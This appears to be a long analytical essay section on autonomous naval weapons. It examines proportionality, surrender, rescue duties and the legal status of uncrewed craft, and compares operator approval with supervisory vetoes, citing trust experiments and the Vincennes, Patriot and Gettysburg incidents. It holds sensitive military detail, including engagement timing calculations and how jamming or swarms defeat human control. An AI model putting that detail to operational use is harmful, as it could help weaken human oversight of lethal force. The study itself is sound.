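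Military advantage is at least as hard to compute. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) imagine an attack on a large garrison that poses no immediate threat, by attackers who know that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. Although the target is military, they consider the attack disproportionate because it would kill soldiers for almost no military advantage. They count enemy combatants' lives in the ethical calculation, which the legal rule usually leaves out. They also count damage to the sea, which is difficult to predict because of wind and tides. Sparrow, a philosopher and founding member of ICRAC, expects machines to remain incapable of such judgements for the foreseeable future, while Lucas, an ethicist who taught at the US Naval Academy, thinks machines may come to make them better than people do.

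### How much precaution an empty craft owes

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the means that will harm civilians least without giving up military advantage, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people. A submarine captain does not have to surface beside an unknown ship to read its name, because the crew could be killed.

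Sparrow and Lucas argue that an uncrewed submarine may need to take more precautions than a crewed one because it has no crew to lose. It might have to release sensor buoys, use active sonar (which sends out a pulse that reveals the sender), surface for a better look, or even wait for a human to authorise the attack. On the strongest version of the argument, fully autonomous attack would be unethical because it is nearly always possible to ask a human first.

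They also reply that a precaution that would probably destroy the craft may not count as feasible even if nobody is aboard, and that friendly forces may be relying on the craft to protect them. Both replies have some weight, but neither makes stealth decisive in every case. If the vehicle in case C could surface and contact its operators, its navy would have to explain what it gained by keeping the vehicle silent, and the answer would differ between a vehicle guarding a fleet under attack and one on a routine patrol.

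Schmitt and Goddard reach the related conclusion, from existing law, that a commander must use an uncrewed craft to approach and verify a doubtful target if one is available and using it is feasible. In their example, a merchant ship with civilians aboard is evading lawful capture, and the commander would have to use an underwater vehicle that could disable its propellers rather than a warship whose weapons would probably do more harm. Uncrewed craft could thus raise the standard of care, provided that navies use them to look more closely at targets and not merely to attack from farther away.

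The duty of care continues after the order to attack. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, for instance because a ferry has come too close. In case A, the operator can see the ferry and send the order to cancel or suspend. In case B, a patrol aircraft might report the ferry to the operators, but they could not send that order. In case C, no one is watching, so the duty to cancel or suspend gives little protection, and the commander would have had to foresee the problem before launch.

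### Surrender, hospital ships and the shipwrecked

Surrender can turn a lawful target into an unlawful one within seconds, without changing its sound or shape. A crew may lower their flag, signal with lights or stop combat manoeuvres, and Schmitt and Goddard agree that an autonomous system would find these signs especially hard to interpret. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that such systems could detect. They also argue that a ship too badly damaged to fight or signal is not necessarily a legitimate target, morally if not legally, and that recognising such a ship takes a knowledge of people and circumstances that humans only sometimes have.

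Schmitt and Goddard do not think this inability would make a craft unlawful. A surrender has to be evident to the other side, and the United States goes further, requiring a force to accept one only when feasible. The navy must redirect or recall the craft from a ship that has surrendered, again only if feasible. This is a plausible reading of the rules for a torpedo already in the water. It is awkward for longer missions, because the less a navy can communicate with its craft, the less it is obliged to do about surrender. If a crew surrendered to the vehicle in case C, no person could receive the signal.

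Hospital ships should be easier to identify, because navies paint them white and mark them with large red crosses or crescents. A camera can detect these markings, but a submerged vehicle that identifies ships by engine noise cannot. It would need the ship's sound in its signature library or a rule against firing at anything it does not recognise. Small coastal rescue craft, lifeboats and life rafts are also protected, but few of them will be in any such library. A hospital ship can lose its protection if it breaks the conditions attached to it, so its status also depends on its conduct.

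After an engagement, the parties must search for survivors. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) explains that the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and shipwrecked members of the armed forces, and that a 1977 protocol extended this protection to civilians. UNIDIR thought armed autonomous craft unlikely to meet the duty to search because navies would not design them for rescue. Making room for survivors would enlarge a craft and lose some of the advantages of having no crew.

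Sparrow and Lucas propose that larger uncrewed craft help survivors without taking them aboard, by dropping inflatable life rafts or locator beacons near them. They also note that sailors have traditionally understood the duty to rescue as applying only to those who can help without endangering their vessel or crew. The duty might therefore require more of an uncrewed craft, which has no crew to endanger, than of a crewed ship. But it might require nothing of a craft without rescue equipment, so a navy could avoid the duty by leaving the equipment out. Sparrow and Lucas argue that sending out armed vessels unable to contribute to a rescue may itself be unethical.

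Communication makes a large difference here too. In case A, the operators can send the survivors' position to the nearest ship. The jammed drone in case B could drop a raft. The vehicle in case C could release a beacon, but the enemy would then know roughly where the torpedo came from. A navy would have to decide before the patrol whether to accept that risk.

### Warship, other vessel or weapon

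Some of these duties depend on an uncrewed craft's legal status. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears its marks, is under the command of a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard concluded in 2017 that a craft with nobody aboard could not meet this definition as it stood. However, according to the Lieber Institute, the new edition of the Newport Manual allows that even a vessel operating independently of human decisions may have its commander and crew on another ship or ashore.

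The label of warship matters because only warships may exercise belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade. Schmitt and Goddard thought navies could still use uncrewed craft that are not warships in combat, as weapons that a warship uses much as it uses torpedoes. But when a craft helps a warship exercise a belligerent right, they require enough control that the warship is still the one exercising it. It is easy to accept that the warship is doing so when an uncrewed boat inspects a suspect ship's hull while a boarding party watches, but much harder when the craft has been out of contact for days.

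Status as a ship also affects where a craft may go. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea, but submarines must travel on the surface when exercising it. In wartime, a neutral state may bar armed uncrewed craft from its territorial sea if it treats both sides alike, but it may not suspend passage through international straits.

Sparrow and Lucas argue that whether an autonomous craft counts as a weapon or a vessel changes how we judge a mistake. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas a warship's firing on a vessel that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. An autonomous craft that counts as a weapon resembles the torpedo, so its commander has to get the facts right only at launch. One that counts as a vessel would itself need some way to recognise surrender. Sparrow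 and Lucas doubt that the torpedo comparison holds when the delay between launch and attack lasts days instead of hours, as it does in case C.

The new edition of the Newport Manual treats the expendable, remotely controlled explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine have used as weapons, not warships. That classification fits a boat that destroys itself in the attack. The missile-armed drone in cases A and B looks more like a small warship, since it fires at others and returns. The vehicle in case C could be classed as either a submarine or a self-propelled mine. Calling it a weapon has the clear advantage, noted by UNIDIR, of leaving no doubt that the people who deploy it are responsible for its use. That label would also invite comparison with the 1907 rules that require some mines and torpedoes to become harmless.

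Neither label means that anyone has meaningful control. A vessel can qualify as a warship under the Newport Manual with its commissioned officer ashore, even if that officer does not know what it is about to attack.

### How uncluttered the sea is

Supporters of autonomy at sea have reason to think that lawful targets are easier to identify there than on land. Sparrow and Lucas accept that there are fewer ships at sea than people on land, that radar and sonar distinguish warships from civilian vessels better than sensors distinguish fighters from bystanders in a street, and that submarines are even easier to identify as military because few civilian ones exist. If robots ever become able to tell lawful from unlawful targets, they expect it to happen first at sea.

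Ships bunch together in straits, ports and shipping lanes, however, so their average density across the ocean understates how crowded those waters are. Zeith counts about 112,500 merchant vessels of at least 100 gross tons at the start of 2025, or one for about every 3,200 km² of the world's 361 million km² of ocean. The count leaves out most small fishing boats, which gather wherever the fish are. UNIDIR thought that sensors could already distinguish warships from protected vessels with high certainty on the high seas, but was less sure about congested waters.

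War can make the crowding worse. PAX's *The new tanker wars and risks to protected areas at sea* reports that after the US and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, merchant vessels became targets almost immediately, and thousands of ships lay moored in the Persian Gulf. A navy also cannot solve the problem by ordering civilians to leave. According to the Newport Manual, Russia still had a duty to spare civilian and neutral ships inside its Black Sea exclusion zone.

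Sparrow and Lucas also identify four kinds of ship that a machine would struggle to recognise as unlawful targets: surrendered warships, disabled warships, merchant ships that are not helping the enemy, and warships of neutral states. A neutral warship may carry the same guns as an enemy warship, or even belong to the same class, so telling them apart can require working out what a ship is doing from where it has been and how it is behaving. A navy could program its craft to attack only ships that are firing, but such craft would be of little use for surprise attacks or for closing an area to the enemy. The problem remains even when no other ships are nearby, because a lone ship could be any of the four.

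Consulting a human in doubtful cases is only a partial remedy. Sparrow and Lucas point out that the craft would have to estimate its own risk of error, which may be no easier than identifying the target. They also worry that autonomous weapons could restrict freedom of navigation without ever hitting the wrong ship, because merchant sailors might refuse to enter waters where the weapons patrol.

Schmitt and Goddard are more confident that existing law can accommodate uncrewed craft, because it regulates each use of a weapon as well as the weapon itself. States must review a new system before using it, and the reviewers should test its sensors, weapons and links together in the waters where the navy intends to use it. A craft that cannot tell a warship from a freighter may pass if there are places where it would meet only warships. It would be unlawful to send the same craft into a port that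 both use, or to have it attack whatever passes along a shared shipping lane, even if it happened to sink a valuable warship. They think craft that attack only submarines with the signature of an enemy class, using weapons that affect only objects under water, would be unlikely to raise questions of proportionality, depending on where and for how long they operated.

The two pairs of writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schmitt and Goddard's case that autonomous attack can be lawful rests mostly on settings where the hard questions seldom arise, while Sparrow and Lucas describe what happens when those questions do arise. Existing law can therefore govern these weapons without permitting most of the missions that navies might want them for. Case C is borderline because its narrow list of targets resembles the submarine case, but its target is on the surface, where a torpedo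 may also endanger fishing crews, rescuers or a ship alongside. Before launch, the commander could have judged that the class was hostile and the area usually quiet, but not whether this ship would still be fighting on the fifth day.

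## A human operator approves each attack

Under operator-in-the-loop control, an uncrewed craft holds fire until a person approves the attack. This comes closest to what Article 36 asked for in 2013, a positive human action behind each individual attack. Senior officers describe their practice this way, although US policy does not require such approval for every weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper in March 2026, during the US war against Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

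### From detection to approval

In case A, the drone reports to its operator once its software has classified the fast boat. A useful report includes a picture of the boat, its position, course and speed, the software's classification and the reasons for it, and a description of whatever else is nearby.

The operator has to establish what the boat is, ideally from a source other than the software's label, such as the picture, a coastal radar or the identity signal that merchant ships broadcast. The operator then makes the legal judgements about the boat's conduct and the likely harm to civilians, and can approve the attack, refuse it or ask for another look. If the operator approves, the drone checks that the order is genuine and that it is still tracking the same boat, then fires.

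An approval should cover one target and expire after a set time. If it allows the drone to attack "hostile boats in this sector", the software picks the targets, and the operator has only set limits in advance. The system also has to treat silence as a refusal, because an operator who must object to stop an attack is supervising the drone rather than approving its attacks.

### Why a person should approve

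Albrecht and colleagues defend this form of control mainly on grounds of accountability. They consider meaningful human control the only answer yet developed to the responsibility gap. They think it works by keeping a person close enough to each decision to be genuinely responsible for the harm. After a wrongful attack, investigators can ask what one named officer saw, knew and decided, which makes it easier to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness.

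Giving final approval for an attack is not enough, however, to make an operator morally responsible for it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight, argues that overseers are responsible only if they understand what is going wrong and how to prevent it, and have caused or contributed to the outcome. The paper also describes a dilemma in which software that narrows the operator's choices may make decisions safer but may also take away the responsibility that was the reason for having an operator.

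Another argument for having a human decide whether to kill is that the human may decline an attack that every rule allows. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, draws on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, who points out that people can feel mercy or pity even for an enemy. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. An operator can spare a boat that is plainly retreating, while a program that attacks whatever meets its criteria will not unless someone foresaw the situation.

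Approving attacks one at a time does little to limit their total number, though. Shereshevsky gives the example of analysts who once found 100 lawful targets in a year but might get 50 a day from software. Even if operators examined each target properly and approved it lawfully, the force would still cause far more destruction than before.

### How approval becomes empty

Albrecht and colleagues call it rubber-stamping when an operator accepts a machine's decision without being able to assess it properly. The operator may lack expertise, information or time.

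Missing information can be hard to notice. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that if the software shows only a single "best" target, the commander never sees the alternatives. A slow underwater link favours short messages, so it would push designers towards showing only one target.

Schwarz explains the danger of haste using a distinction between deliberative and automatic reasoning, which she takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Automatic reasoning is quick and good enough for routine matters, but it suppresses doubt, fits fragments into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who receives a list of targets in mid-combat and fails to notice that one is a civilian aircraft. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites one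 study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less.

Operators may also find it comforting to defer to the machine. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by letting a machine share the blame (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). If that happens, the approval step weakens the sense of responsibility it was supposed to secure.

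Navies and armies often buy targeting software because it is fast. CSET reports that with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in a US Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Albrecht and colleagues argue that adding a human check to an otherwise autonomous system either slows the system down or makes the check meaningless. They would rather have software assist a person who is in charge from the start than have a person veto a machine's decisions. In practice, this means the operator should study the scene before seeing the software's recommendation.

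### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's correct advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) looked for both in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Participants were told that the recommendation came from an AI program or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

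Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Because some of the advice was correct, these figures measure how readily people defer, and only indirectly how often they are wrong to do so.

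Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The totals behind those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot show that it does.

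Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, cadets who were right and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice, and true aversion was lower. By the same reasoning, when wrong advice contradicted cadets, they followed it more than 8.3 per cent of the time.

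Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in simulated drone strikes. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians, and had to remember how one of them was marked. A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. They could not look at the marking again, and nobody told them whether the robot had been right. A naval operator with a clear picture on the screen is better placed than these participants were, but one who has only a line of text may not be.

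Experiments with military personnel and more realistic tasks have found less deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), cited in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. They showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky, describing what appears to be the same research, says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. Giving them more detail closed the gap. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them whether to shoot. Labels that imitated AI object recognition, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

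People may behave differently in a war than in a study. Press reports quoted on Schneier's blog said Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem lay less with individual operators than with the rules they worked under, and an experiment on individuals would not detect it.

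Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts performed tasks from their own work. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Operators could develop the same trust in a naval system that had been right for weeks before its first serious mistake.

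People in these experiments mostly deferred to the advice when they had no good way to check it and resisted when they did, although the radiologists deferred with the image in front of them. The results do not support the claim that operators inevitably approve whatever a system recommends. None of the experiments used naval operators or a poor communications link. For an armed drone, the safest inference is that the operator needs independent evidence and practice with a system that sometimes makes mistakes.

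### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But according to the US Navy's investigation that year, crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress had played a large part, along with the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

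Aegis supplied accurate data from which the crew could have recognised an airliner, but it did not identify the aircraft for them. Its displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. Kahn and colleagues therefore slightly oversimplify the case when they use it as an example of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

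The captain of the Vincennes was on the spot, had full authority and lost no time to a communications link, but still approved an attack on an airliner. A rule that a person must approve each attack would therefore not by itself have prevented the disaster, though a clearer display of altitude over time might have. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, Horowitz and Kahn describe errors that started with a faulty automated identification and were made worse by an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings.

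### Ukraine's naval drones

Human operators steer Ukraine's explosive boats, the best-known armed uncrewed vessels in combat. They watch live video, usually sent by satellite, and guide the boat towards a ship they have chosen. Because the boat is itself the munition, the operator keeps approving the attack for as long as the link lasts. Marine Technology News' *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (2023) calls the boats "self-driving", which could mislead readers into thinking that the boats chose their own targets. The article describes Ukraine's attack on Sevastopol in autumn 2022 as the first successful offensive to combine several armed surface drones with aerial ones. The boats reportedly got past the harbour's defences and damaged several Russian ships.

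An incident the same year showed how much this method depends on whoever provides the link. In a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, Walter Isaacson wrote that Ukrainian drones packed with explosives lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea and washed ashore harmlessly. Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that SpaceX had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the area was covered. In both versions, the drones did not attack after their operators lost contact with them, as operator approval requires, but a private company's decision about coverage determined whether the operators could act.

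In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Ukraine's security service had unveiled an upgraded Sea Baby boat with AI-assisted targeting that distinguishes friend from foe. The software may only identify targets and leave the decision to attack to an operator. Marine Technology News expects the speed of drone swarms to make a human in the loop increasingly redundant, and even a disadvantage. Jamming is another reason to automate, because a boat that can finish an attack without its link to an operator is harder to stop.

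### When contact is lost after approval

An operator may examine a ship, approve an attack on it and then lose contact with the craft, which goes on to complete the attack. Whether the approval still covers the attack depends on what the craft had left to do when contact was lost. If it had already launched the missile, this is like using any fire-and-forget weapon, because a person chose the target and only guidance remained. If it had not yet fired, circumstances could change before it did, and nobody would be able to call off the attack.

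Roff and Moyes's test requires a person to start the use of a technology while the information behind that decision is still relevant. Under this test, the operator's approval covers the attack only if the craft has tracked the same ship without a break, uses the approved weapon, and strikes before the operator's information is out of date. The operator should also have known that the craft might complete the attack on its own. If the craft loses the ship and later finds one that looks similar, the software has selected a new target and the earlier approval does not apply.

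How soon the picture goes out of date depends partly on how fast other vessels could reach the point of impact. If the weapon is dangerous within a radius r, other vessels travel at up to speed v, and a time t passes between the operator's last picture and impact, then the operator needs to have seen clear water around that point to a distance of at least:

R = r + v × t

The table assumes a danger radius of 100 m and a ferry moving at 20 knots (10.3 m/s).

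| Time from last picture to impact | Clear water needed |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds (a missile covering 2 km at 300 m/s) | 0.17 km |
| 97 seconds (an explosive boat covering 2 km at 40 knots) | 1.1 km |
| 10 minutes | 6.3 km |
| 1 hour | 37 km |

An operator can plausibly confirm a kilometre of clear water, even in a fairly busy strait, but not 37 km. The craft could extend the safe period by using its own sensors to look for new arrivals and holding fire if it found any, but software would then be judging whether the attack was still acceptable. The target could also surrender at any moment, even if the water stayed clear. For these reasons, an approval that remains valid after the link is lost should last for seconds or a few minutes, and the operator should set the limit when giving it.

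### The model in the three cases

Operator approval works in case A, as long as the operator uses the available minute to look at the boat itself. It works less well against several boats at once. If three appear together, the drone's last chance to fire at each comes 146 seconds later. An operator who needs 60 seconds for each boat would decide after about 70, 130 and 190 seconds, too late for the third. A hurried operator might instead approve all three attacks after a glance, which would follow the procedure without giving the operator meaningful control. The navy could assign more operators, but an enemy can probably add cheap boats faster than a navy can train people to judge them.

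In case B, the jamming starts before the operators have answered, so the drone must not fire. The boat may then sink the drone or get past it to the ships the drone was guarding. Holding fire preserves human control, but the enemy learns that jamming can stop the drone from firing. A navy that accepts this model therefore cannot rely on such a drone as the only defence of anything important. If an operator had approved the attack just before the jamming began, the drone could fire within the time limit, as long as it had kept track of the boat.

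Case C does not satisfy the model because the commander approved attacks on a class of warship, and nobody has approved an attack on this particular ship. If the vehicle detects the warship by sound from 10 km away and the ship is approaching at 15 knots, the vehicle has about 21 minutes before the ship arrives, which could be long enough to surface, report and receive an answer. But surfacing may reveal the vehicle to the warship. Under this model, the navy has to accept that risk or use the vehicle only to watch and report.

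## A human supervisor can stop an attack

Under supervisory control, a weapon attacks unless the person monitoring it stops the attack. If the supervisor is distracted, the weapon still fires, whereas a weapon that needs an operator's approval for each attack would stay idle.

US policy allows a weapon to choose its own targets while a human supervisor can stop the attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) says it is a myth that the United States requires a human in the loop. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that people do not have meaningful control if a robot chooses the target and they can only veto its choice. Whether his standard is too strict depends on what a supervisor can learn and do before the weapon fires.

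### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work under either model. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working with the system, describes both in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

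Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and a nuclear war would have justified great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it starts.

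Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, also has modes with different degrees of autonomy. Breaking Defense explained in a report on the Pentagon's 2023 policy that an overwhelmed operator can switch Aegis to a fully automated mode, in which the computer picks its own targets and fires. The crew sees aircraft and missiles as tracks on a display, with labels such as "friendly" or "unknown". Officers can order the ship to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement.

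Those orders can come too late. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second missed by one or two plane-lengths. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what others had taken for a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for three hours, and the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times does not report which mode Aegis was in, so either a person or a program may have begun the attack. In either case, the accident is evidence that people may be slow to stop one.

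Phalanx, the gun many warships use as a last defence against missiles and aircraft, leaves a supervisor even less time. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so it will fire 150 rounds before a supervisor who needs two seconds to react can stop it, and it can empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. If the gun opens fire when a missile travelling at 300 m/s is 2 km away, the missile is less than seven seconds from the ship. In practice, the crew's most important decision is whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

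### Dividing 83 seconds

Suppose a warship's radar detects an incoming missile at 25 km. At 300 m/s, the missile will arrive in:

25,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 83 seconds

To detect a missile flying 5 m above the waves at that distance, the radar must be about 23 m above the water. If the ship's interceptor averages 600 m/s and the captain wants it to meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship, the interceptor needs about 8 seconds to get there. The missile travels another 2.5 km in that time, so the ship must launch by the time the missile is 7.5 km away.

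| Time since detection | Distance to missile | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 km | The radar detects the missile |
| 10 s | 22 km | The software finishes classifying it |
| 53 s | 9 km | Last chance to give a veto, if the order takes 5 s to carry out |
| 58 s | 7.5 km | The ship launches its interceptor |
| 67 s | 5 km | The interceptor meets the missile |
| 83 s | 0 km | The missile hits the ship if the interceptor misses |

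The supervisor has 43 seconds to assess the threat, which may be enough to check another sensor or call a friendly aircraft. This is the longest the supervisor could have, because it assumes the system waits until the last moment to fire. A captain would normally prefer to fire earlier to leave time for another shot. If the ship launches as soon as the software has classified the missile, the supervisor has no time to veto the launch. The interceptor would meet the missile about 24 seconds later, and the supervisor could stop the attack in that time only if the interceptor can be aborted in flight. The time available for a veto depends on the firing policy as well as the speed of the threat.

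### Why armed forces accept supervision

The strongest reason for having an operator supervise the system rather than approve each interception is that several missiles may arrive together. A supervisor can let the system deal with obvious threats and concentrate on a doubtful one. Hawley is sceptical of automation but accepts that operators may be unable to keep up with a large missile attack if they must approve each shot or if they interfere too often.

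Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports both sides. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements shot down friendly aircraft. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives.

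Stopping an incoming missile is also less morally demanding for the supervisor than sinking a ship, because a missile has no one aboard. The supervisor mainly has to prevent mistakes. Against a crewed boat, the supervisor's failure to intervene would take the place of a decision to kill, which falls short of the positive human action that Article 36 asked for in 2013.

### How many craft one person can supervise

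Supervision also promises to save staff, since one person could watch several drones that rarely need help. Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of craft one person can handle *fan-out*. In its simplest form, it depends on how long a craft can safely go without attention and how long the supervisor spends on it each time:

fan-out ≈ 1 + (time without attention ÷ time spent on each craft)

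If each drone boat needs one minute of attention after every ten minutes alone, one person could in theory handle at most 11 boats. This calculation assumes that requests never overlap and that the supervisor needs no time to rest or to work out what is happening around the next boat.

An enemy would try to make the requests arrive together. If each of the 11 boats detected a possible attacker at the same moment, then with the timings in case A, the supervisor could finish only two reviews before the deadline, and the other nine boats would fire without review. An operator who had to approve each attack would be just as overloaded, but those nine boats would hold fire.

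A navy could overestimate how many craft one person can supervise. When an operator must approve each attack, overload causes delays and missed targets, which commanders will notice. A supervised system keeps working at full speed even if its supervisor examines very little, so overload may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A sensible test would count how many targets a supervisor can properly assess before the deadline during a simultaneous attack, and the navy would use the result to set the number of craft.

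### What a real veto requires

A supervisor needs attention, understanding, time and a working link. A lack of any one of these can make the veto useless.

Supervisors struggle to stay attentive because they spend most of their time waiting. After the Patriot accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant. Long periods without errors make them complacent, and those who have not been controlling a system take longer to notice a problem and respond. The experiments on automation bias suggest a similar danger, though they mostly tested people who had been asked for a decision.

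Supervisors also have to understand the system well enough to recognise when it is wrong. Hawley argues that automation often increases the need for training, because supervisors must know how the software reaches its results and still be able to judge a situation without it. In Hawley's view, a supervised system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Patriot's crews were less trained and less experienced after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army believed the system had performed well. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to keep track of the airspace had "atrophied" over 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles.

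The conditions can also fail together. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful when communications are poor and decisions must be fast. In those situations, AI is also more likely to make mistakes, people are more likely to trust it too much, and nobody may be able to step in. The argument does not rule out supervised missile defence, but it means a navy should not assume that a supervisor who performs well in a calm exercise will also do so in battle.

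### The Patriot accidents of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system misclassified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad. The Tornado's automatic identification system had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's crew had only a limited picture of the airspace because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

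The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. In the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile, so the accident looks more like a hasty approval than a failure to stop an automatic launch. But the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic. The operating mode may have made little difference to a crew with a minute to act and almost no independent evidence.

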